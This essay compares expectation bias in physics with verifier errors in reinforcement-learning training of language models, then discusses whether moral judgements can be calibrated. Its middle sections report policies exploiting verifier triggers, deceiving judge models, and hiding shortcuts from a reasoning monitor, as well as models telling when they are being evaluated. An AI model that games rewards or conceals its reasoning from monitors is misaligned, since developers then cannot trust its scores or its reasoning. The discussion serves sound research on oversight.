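A developer whose model has improved as much as she hoped may never run the control with random rewards. Scientists face the same temptation. If they search harder for mistakes when a reading looks wrong than when it looks right, they can bias a result without falsifying anything. In training by reward, the policy can also push the reading in one direction, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

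### Stopping when the answer looks right

Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 100 but the textbooks give 99. Many laboratories measure it. Each apparatus is equally likely to have a fault that lowers the reading by 1, a fault that raises it by 1, or no fault at all. A physicist who reads 99 agrees with the textbook and publishes. One who reads 100 checks her apparatus, finds nothing wrong and publishes 100. One who reads 101 checks hers, finds the fault, repairs it and also publishes 100. The average published value is

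(99 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 99.67.

Every repair was justified, and the published results are typically closer to the truth than the raw readings. But the raw readings would have averaged 100 over many laboratories, because their errors would have cancelled out. The physicists removed only the errors that moved readings away from the textbook value, so further replications of this kind would make everyone more confident in 99.67.

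This is expectation bias, the subject of Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. The most famous example comes from a 1974 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman. Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment gave a slightly low value for the electron's charge because he had used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose only gradually because physicists looked for errors when their number was well above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close to his.

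The published values support only part of this story. In units of 10⁻²¹ coulombs, the electron's charge is 160.22, and Millikan's value in 1913 was 159.2. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that revisits the episode, lists three later results: 159.24 in 1928, 159.88 in 1929 and 160.31 in 1931. The values rise, but most of the correction happened within about three years, and the last value is slightly too high. Much of the correction came from X-ray experiments, a cross-check that exposed Millikan's error because it didn't depend on the viscosity of air.

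Better evidence for the uneven scrutiny that Feynman described comes from the physicist Raymond Birge's 1929 review of the values of the physical constants. Birge wrote that including Erik Bäcklin's new X-ray result would make the average "suspiciously high", and left it out. He then averaged Millikan's value with a less accurate X-ray result that agreed with it. Birge reasonably thought that a pioneering experiment probably contained undiscovered systematic errors, but he seems to have worried less about such errors in the X-ray experiment that gave the expected answer. Further X-ray work, an electron diffraction measurement and new oil-drop experiments then all gave higher values, and by 1937 physicists had settled on about 160.1.

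Millikan also recorded more drops than he published. Allan Franklin argued that leaving them out barely changed the value but made it look more precise. The physicist David Goodstein examined the notebooks and concluded that Millikan left out only drops he had not fully observed. Whoever is right, the small stated uncertainty probably made higher values harder to believe.

### Blind analysis and a planted gravitational wave

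In a blind analysis, researchers hide the answer from themselves until they have finished looking for mistakes. For example, a computer can add a secret number to the result. If the secret number is 7.3, the three physicists in the example see 106.3, 107.3 and 108.3, and cannot tell whose result agrees with the textbook. They must therefore decide on other grounds how much to check the apparatus, and they commit to publishing whatever remains after the computer subtracts the 7.3. They all publish 100 if they all check thoroughly, and if none of them checks, their errors at least average out.

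Blinding removes only the bias that comes from knowing the answer. If Millikan had analysed his drops blind, he would still have used the wrong viscosity and obtained a value that was too low.

The physicists at LIGO tested themselves as well as their detectors with fake signals called blind injections. A few members of the collaboration could secretly make the detectors' mirrors move as a gravitational wave would. In September 2010 the LIGO and Virgo teams noticed what looked like a strong signal. They analysed it for about six months and prepared a paper announcing the discovery, then learned in March 2011 that it was a blind injection.

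Weber's rivals had injected pulses too, but they knew when to look for them. The blind injection tested whether a large group would notice an unexpected signal and reason carefully about it while believing it might be real. It also gave the physicists a standing reason to doubt exciting results. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, they checked early on whether somebody had injected it.

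### Hidden tests and a second score

Developers can blind themselves by setting aside test problems that never contribute to the reward and that nobody on the team looks at until they have decided how to train the model and which version to report. If they check the test score every week before then and keep the changes that raise it, they are steering towards the test even though the training algorithm never uses it.

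Developers can search for errors in only one direction without noticing. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5 percent of which were correct. Rescuing those answers is clearly worthwhile, but a developer who re-examines only rejected answers can find only false negatives, so every correction raises the pass rate and the false positives remain. One method in the survey uses a small model during training to recheck only the answers that the main checker rejects. According to the survey, nobody has reported how often the small model wrongly accepts an answer.

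Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers report an oracle reward, a more trustworthy score of the policy's outputs, alongside the training reward. In one run on logic puzzles, the two scores began to separate at about step 250 and were 3.5 points out of 10 apart by step 500. Developers who looked only at the training reward would have seen what appeared to be steady progress.

In another study, policies trained with judges that reasoned before grading learned to produce outputs that also deceived the oracle, the stronger judge serving as the standard. The policies achieved a win rate of 89.6 percent on creative writing tasks. A developer who saw the two judges' scores rise together would have been reassured by agreement that came from deceiving both.

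The survey also describes something close to a blind injection. Researchers planted eight biases in judges and trained policies on their scores. The policies learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps. An AI auditor that could not see the judge flagged all six of those runs. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose these biases, and real ones may be harder to recognise.

### Nature does not adapt to the thermometer

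Blinding works in physics partly because the researcher is the only one with an interest in the result. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the point in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by comparing nature with a chess opponent. Nature can be very hard to understand, but it does not change its methods when a physicist works them out. A chess opponent looks for mistakes to exploit. Wiener concluded that a physicist's success depends on his best moments, while a chess player's depends more on his worst.

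A policy can cause the same trouble without scheming like a chess player. Suppose that 1 percent of its outputs follow a pattern that the verifier always accepts, although the answers are worthless. The policy's other outputs are right 20 percent of the time, and the verifier judges them all correctly. About 80 percent of all outputs are wrong, and the verifier accepts only one in eighty of these, so J is about 0.99. A developer who calibrated the verifier on these outputs would conclude that it was very accurate.

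But the worthless pattern earns an average reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.2. If each update raises the odds of the pattern by 10%, they go from 1 to 99 at the start to about 1.2 to 1 after 50 updates and 139 to 1 after 100. By then, even though nobody has changed the verifier, J is below 0.01 unless the honest attempts have improved.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Random reward errors are not exploitable, because no feature of the output predicts them. The analogy between science and training is weakest on exploitability, because air temperature does not change in response to a thermometer's errors, however systematic they are.

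### Planting an error on purpose

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage such errors do by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew both the intended and the observed reward. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with each kind of error. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6 percent of the problems correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2 percent.

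| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
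| Accepts any answer that contains a different word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the models ended up far worse than before training. The two words had such different effects because they came with different habits. The models could include the less harmful word and still do the arithmetic properly. Any answer containing it got full marks, right or wrong, so the reward did little to improve the models further. The more harmful word came with a style of answer in which the models wrote out a procedure they could not carry out and then made up the result. Training reinforced that whole style along with the word.

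Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 51 short phrases as triggers. They calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse answers containing the phrase score on average than other answers to the same problem, according to the perfect verifier. One phrase appeared in 12.8 percent of the original model's outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to about 2 percent. Another had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9 percent of outputs. The model learned to answer correctly without it and reached 89 percent accuracy.

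In the second case, correct answers without the phrase presumably multiplied before the phrase could become common. Phrases that accompanied better answers tended to become common and keep accuracy at a middling level. Each phrase had only one training run, so the pattern across all of them is more reliable than any single pair.

A verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right one made fewer mistakes at the start than a verifier that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. J would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided verifier systematically pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low.

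### Errors the policy could not use

When Egashira and colleagues made the most harmful error occur only half the time, the models no longer exploited it and training was only slightly delayed. When the error occurred 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model seemed to be collapsing at first, then began to recover after about step 100.

Average rewards may explain why. If the error always fires, a worthless answer with the trigger earns 1, which no honest policy can beat. If the error fires 80 percent of the time, the worthless answer earns 0.8 on average, so honest work earns more once its accuracy passes 80 percent. If it fires 50 percent of the time, honest work only has to pass 50 percent accuracy. Gupta and Joshi instead say that the error that fires half the time had too low a conditional advantage. That can't be right, because conditional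 advantage depends only on the perfect verifier's scores, not on how often the error fires.

Other systematic errors did little harm because the policies could not reliably produce the answers that triggered them, or never produced them at all. When the verifier accepted every answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models mostly could not hit the range reliably and training was only delayed, except when the range was wide or close to the natural length of answers. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word that had ruined the other two, so its training went almost exactly as it would have with a perfect verifier.

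Errors in real verifiers can also be harmless. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

Systematic false negatives can even correct themselves, because a policy earns more reward by avoiding the answers that trigger them. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic much as usual. This solves the problem only if the developers don't mind which language the model uses.

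An error that one policy failed to exploit may still be unsafe. When researchers trained a policy ten times on mathematics with the same fallible judge, it found a way to cheat and collapsed in five of the runs. A stronger policy might also find an error that a weaker one missed. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as much as on the verifier, which is another way a verifier differs from a thermometer.

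### How often a trusted check is needed

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. When an error had only held accuracy down, using the perfect verifier for one step in ten brought training most of the way back to normal. When the error had caused a collapse, one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but one in two prevented it.

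A worthless answer with the trigger earns an average reward of 0.5 if there is a trusted check at every second step, and 0.9 if there is one at every tenth step. An average of 0.9 is about as much as a well-trained honest policy can get.

Even when the checks succeeded, the policies usually kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and only the trusted steps provided any training signal about arithmetic. If the developers later dropped the trusted checks, no remaining reward would depend on the answers being correct.

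These runs produced 256 outputs per step, so checking half of 500 steps means grading 64,000 outputs, and checking a tenth means grading 12,800. A calculator can provide trusted checks for arithmetic with almost no effort. But if the trusted check is an expert reading medical answers, grading 64,000 of them would defeat the purpose of having an automatic verifier.

Developers can instead repair the verifier when they discover an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained judges to reject inputs that had fooled them. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses caused by false positives stopped. But a new search found other inputs that the repaired judges still accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. Such repairs make exploits harder for a policy to find, which may be enough for a given policy and length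 of training, but they don't show that no exploitable error is left.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can use this text as another instrument, because a shortcut often appears in the reasoning before the policy takes it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to a model's written reasoning during a small training run. Google did not release any model from that run.

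*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, during training, wording that openly discussed shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 percent rise. It would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and about 80 at the end, a fall of only a tenth, while the number it left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to about 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the model had improved a lot when its behaviour was getting worse.

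The wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one comparison.

A model's reasoning can also misrepresent its behaviour even when nobody penalises talk of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from the original model. These models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so the penalty preserved the text even as the behaviour changed. Keeping a monitor's readings out of the reward is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the readings will stay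 accurate.

### When people are the ones being measured

Social scientists study subjects that can react to being measured. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued at about the same time that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, a school judged by test scores may teach to the test, which raises scores but makes the education worse.

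Goodhart's law is a tendency, and sometimes pursuing an imperfect measure still does good. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates both outcomes with a simple model. Suppose that people care equally about two things, *x* and *y*, so that the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best situation has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If people can measure only *x* and pursue it as far as they can, they end up with *x* at 4.25 and *y* at 0. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each.

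In the first case, the total can rise before it falls. Starting from 3 of each, people can use their remaining resources to increase *x* to about 3.58, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, they can gain more *x* only by giving up *y*. A developer who checks the true value early in training could see a real improvement and wrongly assume it will continue. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied show a similar trade-off between completeness and conciseness.

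People sometimes go further and learn to recognise the test itself. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. The laboratory instruments were accurate, but the cars emitted more on the road. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 proposal for reforming AI oversight, warns that AI models could do the same without being instructed to, and notes that leading models can already sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. Hiding a test from the policy beforehand gives less protection if the policy can recognise the test when it is run.

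The proposal argues that AI systems adapt to measurement faster than people do. People are often stubborn and overlook obvious ways to raise a score, and an organisation needs time to learn how a test works. When a model is trained by reward, the algorithm adjusts it directly to the measure. This is true of scores used as rewards, but the proposal extends the argument too readily to benchmarks in general. A benchmark that developers use only for evaluation does not change the model being tested. It influences later models through the developers' choices, or because its questions leak into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with several benchmarks and GPT-4. People are involved in both cases and can try to stop this influence.

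Developers also have an advantage over people who measure institutions. A school or a car company can hide its methods, hire lawyers and lobby for a more lenient test, and economists can't rerun a country's monetary policy to find out which statistic misled them. Developers can save copies of a learned policy, rerun its training with a different reward and inspect millions of its outputs.

### Oversight that expects its measures to fail

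Issues in Science and Technology proposes that regulators and auditors regularly ask whether they can still trust their measures. Regulators and auditors would use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single combined score. For an automated hiring system, these might cover how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up in new settings. Each major evaluation would also have a sunset clause and would lapse unless someone showed it still worked.

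Overseers would also study how a measure fails. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, scores that become nearly identical across leading systems, test questions that turn up in training data, and benchmark gains without matching gains in real use. As an existing example of planned revision, the proposal cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks for a plan describing how an AI-enabled medical device may change after approval and how those changes will be tested.

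The advice to use several measures is good as long as some of them stay out of the reward. If developers add every measure to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit their shared errors, as it did with ensembles of reward models. Sunset clauses are cruder because they depend on the calendar, and a benchmark could become useless within a month or stay informative for years. The incomplete software tests whose errors never spread are a counterexample, at least over 800 steps, to the proposal's claim that every measure decays under enough pressure.

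Most of the warning signs are also ambiguous. Scores may reach the maximum, or leading systems may score alike, either because models have learned to game a test or because they have become good at what it measures. The best way to tell the difference is to compare scores with results in real use, but somebody has to collect those results. According to the proposal, a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that developers and regulators put far more effort into testing systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards, and that monitoring methods are still at an early stage.

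## Test whether moral judgements can be calibrated

A developer who doubts a benchmark can check it against how the system performs in real use, which she can observe without the benchmark. Someone who doubts a moral judgement has no obvious independent check. She can reconsider the case, compare it with similar cases or ask other people, but these only give her more moral judgements. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements can support a moral theory as observations support a scientific one.

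### Fitting principles to judgements

The most widely used method in moral philosophy resembles fitting a theory to data. An inquirer starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until they fit. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had described the same procedure for logic in 1955. People accept a rule of inference because it fits the inferences they already accept, but they give up an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to abandon. Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, calls the method "simply a familiar kind of standard scientific method with a new name".

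The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted only "considered" judgements, from people who are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. He excluded other judgements, including hesitant ones, for much the same reason that an astronomer discards readings from a cloudy night.

Sometimes a judgement about a particular case leads people to reject a moral principle. Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, considers the principle that if either one person or five people must die, one should always save the five. In an emergency room, a doctor can save one badly injured patient by devoting all her resources to him, or let him die and save five others. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. But suppose that five patients each need a different organ, and that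 a healthy man who is in hospital for routine tests is a match for all of them. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up. Most people are much more confident that this would be wrong than they were of the principle, so they reject the principle or look for a narrower one.

In other cases, people revise the judgement. Norman Daniels, a prominent follower of Rawls, gives an example in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Many people believe that rationing medical treatment by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race, because both traits seem morally irrelevant. But everyone ages, whereas people don't change race. If a health service offers a treatment only to people under 75, and keeps that rule throughout everyone's life, each person has access to it at the same ages. A rule based on race would give some people access for life and others none. Someone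 who accepts this reasoning may change her mind and conclude that rationing by age is sometimes permissible. She might still object on behalf of people who are already 80 when the rule is introduced, since they never had the treatment when they were younger.

Someone who drops a judgement should explain why they once held it. Brun (2013), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, imagines a supporter of gay marriage who relies on the principle that consenting adults may marry as they choose, and then finds he can't also maintain that polygamy is wrong. He can say that he never felt strongly about polygamy, or that his view of it was a cultural prejudice.

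Explaining a moral judgement as a prejudice is like explaining an odd reading by a fault in the apparatus, but it is harder to check. OPERA physicists could test their loose connector without deciding whether neutrinos travel faster than light. It is unclear how the supporter of gay marriage could test whether his old view of polygamy was a prejudice without first deciding whether polygamy is wrong. He may also look for prejudice only behind the judgements that conflict with his principle. The remaining judgements would then fit the principle too well, as measurements of the electron's charge for a time fitted Millikan's value too closely.

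### Coherence and initial credibility

Rawls and Daniels intended what they call wide reflective equilibrium to do more than summarise what somebody already thinks. The inquirer also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about matters such as human psychology and the nature of persons. Daniels adds that the background theories should rest on different judgements from those that support the principle.

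The current Stanford entry illustrates why. Suppose someone judges that nobody should be very badly off and adopts this as a principle of justice. She then supports the principle with two theories. The first is that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and the second is that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the second theory only because she thinks nobody should be very badly off, the theories add no support, just as counting the same instrument reading twice doesn't confirm it.

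The utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt objected that coherence does not make beliefs credible, because fiction can be coherent too. Most defenders of the method accept that coherence is not enough. Brun holds that at least some judgements need a minimal credibility that does not come from their fit with other judgements. It is enough if learning that somebody judges an act to be wrong makes it more probable that the act is wrong.

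That condition is equivalent to requiring a positive Youden's J. Suppose that 30 percent of the acts in some class are wrong, and that a person condemns 60 percent of the wrong acts and 40 percent of the permissible ones. Her J is 0.2. When she condemns an act, the probability that it is wrong rises from 30 percent to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 39 percent.

Many judges this weak could together provide strong evidence if their errors were independent, but people who grew up in the same culture probably share many errors. A worse problem is that nobody can calculate J without knowing which acts are wrong. Brun's condition describes what moral judgements would have to be like, but doesn't establish whether they are like that.

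### The proton and the cat

Harman's challenge is that we may have no reason to think moral judgements respond to moral facts at all. He does not rest it on observation being theory-laden, which he finds as true of science as of ethics. Someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight has to know about cats, children and fire to see what is happening. She may also see immediately that it is wrong, which requires moral views.

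He finds one when he asks why people make the observations they do. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Her training partly explains the thought, but the best explanation also includes a proton that caused the trail. If her training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one.

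A person who sees children set a cat on fire thinks, "That's wrong." To explain why she thinks so, we have to mention the children, the fire and her moral sensibility. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation, so her reaction is evidence about her but apparently not about morality.

Harman also considers whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since nobody observes numbers either. Physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations indirectly support it, but he thinks nobody needs moral principles to explain an observation.

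In *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, Pust (2001) reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that, apart from claims about which judgements she makes, a person is justified in believing only what helps to explain why she makes those judgements. The second is that moral claims don't help to explain why she makes them. Together, the premises imply that nobody is justified in believing any moral claim.

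Pust thinks the first premise is self-defeating, and his parallel argument about theories of knowledge suggests why. The premise is a claim about when beliefs are justified. Psychologists may be able to explain people's judgements about justification without assuming that any of those judgements are true. If so, the premise implies that nobody is justified in believing it. This is a good reason not to accept the premise without exceptions, and Harman thought a similar principle too strong. But answering one argument against trusting moral judgements doesn't give us a reason to trust them.

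### Would the judgement change if the facts did?

Nicholas Sturgeon, another American philosopher, rejects the second premise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his reply in steps, starting with a test: if a supposed fact is irrelevant to why an event happened, the event would have happened without it. Sturgeon applies this by asking whether the observer would still have judged the children's behaviour wrong if it had not been. For it not to be wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat, and she would not have condemned that.

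The answer depends on the observer. Someone who hates children and disapproves of whatever they do would also have condemned them for stroking the cat, so the wrongness of the act does not explain his judgement, just as the air temperature does not explain the reading of a thermometer that is stuck at 22. Sturgeon thinks most people are not like this.

Sturgeon also argues that moral facts explain events. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) gives his example of slavery, which existed long before vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon attributes this opposition partly to slavery in North America being much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

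Harman could object that Sturgeon has changed too much, and that a test of whether wrongness matters should remove only the wrongness and keep the children, the petrol and the cat as they were. The observer would presumably react just as before. Sturgeon agrees, but replies that the physicist would fail the same test. If her theory were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she saw a proton when she looked at the same trail.

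This reply is right that both observers depend on a background theory, but the physicist can do more to test hers. She can put the chamber in a magnetic field and see whether the track bends as a proton's should, or use a detector that works on another principle. The corresponding moral theory is that pointless cruelty is wrong, and it is hard to think of a way to test it that doesn't consist of making further moral judgements.

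Sturgeon and Harman's side also disagree about which facts provide the explanation. Another of Sturgeon's examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Woodworth was, in the phrase Sturgeon uses, "no damned good". Harman's side can explain what he did by his being vain, indecisive and indifferent to the people he was meant to help, without adding that he was a bad person. Sturgeon answers that his badness consisted of these traits. He compares this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which people learned by investigation rather than by stipulation.

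If Sturgeon is right, moral judgement resembles an instrument that reliably responds to cruelty, vanity and the like. This would rule out the idea that moral judgements are only about the person who makes them. But a temperature sensor in the sun also responds reliably, to its own temperature rather than the air's. One still has to show that what people respond to when they condemn an act is what makes acts wrong. According to Pomona's notes, Sturgeon cannot easily explain how people discover this.

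### Galileo's telescope

Cummins thinks that this can't be shown in any useful way. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. According to Cummins, the right response was to point it at things whose size, shape and colour people already knew, and see what distortions it introduced. He asks whether philosophers could do the same for their intuitions, by which he means their immediate judgements about cases. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lays out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

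1. To calibrate intuitions, philosophers need cases where they know the right answer without relying on intuition.
2. Experts' intuitions can't supply the answers, because nobody has calibrated those either. Cases that everyone already agrees on are no use, because there is no point in giving a test that everybody is known to pass.
3. This leaves a well-developed theory of the subject, which philosophers accept for other reasons, such as its simplicity and fertility.
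4. Such a theory would answer all their questions about the subject, so they would no longer need intuitions.

Philosophers can therefore calibrate intuition only when they do not need it. Cummins adds that intuitions probably come from theories people hold without realising it, and that these theories are likely to be inaccurate.

The fourth step is the weakest, because having some of the answers is not the same as having all of them. A teacher can test a calculator on ten problems she knows how to solve, then use it for one she can't. Galileo's telescope was used in a similar way. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that it was tested on towers and other objects on Earth. Nobody could test it on lunar mountains of known height, and opponents such as Martin Horky argued that it might work on Earth but fail in the heavens. If calibration has to cover the whole range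 in which an instrument will be used, Galileo's telescope wasn't calibrated either.

### Would sight, memory or a thermometer pass?

Irikefe's main reply is that perception would fail Cummins's test too. An ophthalmologist tests a patient's sight by asking her to read letters from a chart, but he relies on his own eyes to know what is on the chart. Anyone who tested his eyes relied on their own, and the chain eventually reaches eyesight that nobody has tested. Since Cummins rules out any source that needs calibration, nobody's sight could qualify. Irikefe concludes that the standard is wrong, because sight is a source of knowledge if anything is.

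Memory is also hard to check independently. A woman can compare her memories of a holiday with the diary she kept, but she trusts the diary partly because she remembers writing it honestly. And if the diary recorded everything, she would not need her memory. Still, a diary that covers ten days of the holiday can show how well she remembers those days, which gives her some reason to trust her memory of the rest. Early thermometers would also have failed a test that required an independent standard, since Regnault could compare them only with other thermometers.

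The philosopher Brian Weatherson has pointed out that people can check one sense against another, but intuitions don't seem to divide into kinds that could be checked against each other. Irikefe replies that touch is just as uncalibrated as sight, so using one to test the other still breaks Cummins's rule.

That answers Cummins, but it doesn't remove the difference Weatherson describes. Two uncalibrated methods can support each other if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake, which is why people believed Perrin's results. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so a person who sees and touches it learns something about her eyes. If she finds it wrong to cut up the man in Room 306, and still finds it wrong when she imagines herself as his sister, she has probably used the same moral sensibility twice.

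Avner Baz, who also presses the calibration challenge, thinks that the world corrects people's everyday judgements, whereas a philosopher with a mistaken intuition risks nothing worse than "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". Irikefe answers that contact with reality does not guarantee accuracy. In a survey of almost 700 American adults, researchers showed photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen percent of Trump voters and 3 percent of nonvoters chose Trump's, although the photograph showed the grounds half empty.

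This is a good example of bias in reports of what people see, but it also supports Baz's argument. The researchers knew which answers were wrong because they could establish the size of the crowds without asking anyone who had a stake in the answer. Researchers have no such check for answers to moral questions.

### Working outwards from easy cases

In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012) think that Cummins set an impossible standard but that philosophers have not met a reasonable one. In what they call extrapolative calibration, an inquirer needs reliable answers for part of the subject and a theory of how the instrument works that gives her reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere. For the telescope, this theory would explain how lenses bend light from both towers and the Moon.

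Weinberg and colleagues conclude that there is no good option yet, although there might be in future. Ordinary judgements about easy cases would be a natural starting point, but they see no theory that extends the reliability of those judgements to the cases that interest philosophers. Expert or especially careful judgements might cover those cases, but nobody has shown that they are reliable.

Irikefe thinks philosophers already have the missing theory, which is that they classify imaginary cases with the same abilities people use every day to tell whether somebody knows something or has been cruel. He expects these abilities to work in "mundane" cases, which could easily happen given how the world is, even if they are rare, like winning a lottery. He has less confidence in them when the story involves rays from outer space that give someone a brain lesion. He accepts that experiments must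 settle the matter, since the wording of a realistic case may still mislead people.

His best evidence comes from judgements about knowledge. In one story, a man believes that his wife is in hospital because the hospital he phones has a patient with her name. That patient is somebody else, but his wife has had a heart attack on her way home and is in hospital too, so his belief happens to be true. A 2001 study suggested that people from different cultures disagree about whether the believer in such a story has knowledge. Several later studies failed to replicate that result. When Machery and colleagues presented the hospital story in 23 countries and 17 languages, roughly 70 to 90 percent of participants agreed with most philosophers that the man does not know his wife is in hospital.

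That agreement is impressive, and anyone who gave up on intuitions in 2001 because of the earlier study was too hasty. But it shows only that people's instruments agree with each other. It also concerns knowledge, and there is reason to doubt that Irikefe's theory extends to morality. Slavery was mundane in the societies that practised it. Many people there could presumably recognise ordinary cruelty between neighbours, yet they saw nothing wrong with slavery. If they were mistaken, their abilities failed them on a familiar case. Whether a case could easily happen is therefore a poor guide to whether people will judge it well.

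### Daniels on the missing account

Daniels concedes part of Weinberg's complaint. He grants that theory can give people reason to reject considered judgements, as it can with observations. But scientists can usually explain why their observations are reliable, often by tracing how an object causes a reading. Nobody has a comparable explanation for moral judgements, and modern defenders of reflective equilibrium don't believe in a special moral sense that would supply one.

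He responds partly that critics are making the wrong comparison. Harvard University's *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) quotes him as arguing that moral judgements are more like theoretical statements than observations, because people readily give reasons for them. An observer who is asked why she thinks the air is at 22 degrees points to her thermometer and how she placed it. If she is asked why it would be wrong to cut up the man in Room 306, she is much more likely to mention that he hasn't consented than to describe the conditions in which she formed her opinion.

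Daniels is right about how people defend their moral views, but the problem remains. If someone is asked why the lack of consent matters so much, their reasons have to end somewhere, usually in a judgement for which they can give no further reason.

Daniels also considers the demand premature. Philosophers may need a much better moral theory before they can say what moral facts are and then explain how people detect them. Thermometry gives him some support, since useful thermometers came before a good theory of heat. But their makers could already see progress, because readings from different instruments came closer together. A defender of Daniels would want to point to similar convergence in ethics. The method itself doesn't guarantee it, because someone with strange enough starting beliefs could reach equilibrium on almost anything, as the philosopher Michael DePaul observes.

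Critics who would rather do without moral judgements face a version of the same problem. Brandt proposed choosing moral principles on the basis of desires that have survived exposure to facts and logic. Daniels replies that the upbringing and institutions that may have distorted people's judgements have also shaped their desires. Relying on desires instead of judgements may therefore be like replacing one instrument with another that has the same error.

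### Order and framing

An instrument should give the same reading when nothing relevant has changed, and we can test this without knowing the right answer. Moral judgements sometimes fail this test.

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of the wording. For example, they may approve of a treatment that will save 200 of 600 patients and reject one that will let 400 of the 600 die. An order effect occurs when a judgement about one case depends on which case came before it. Philosophers often compare two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

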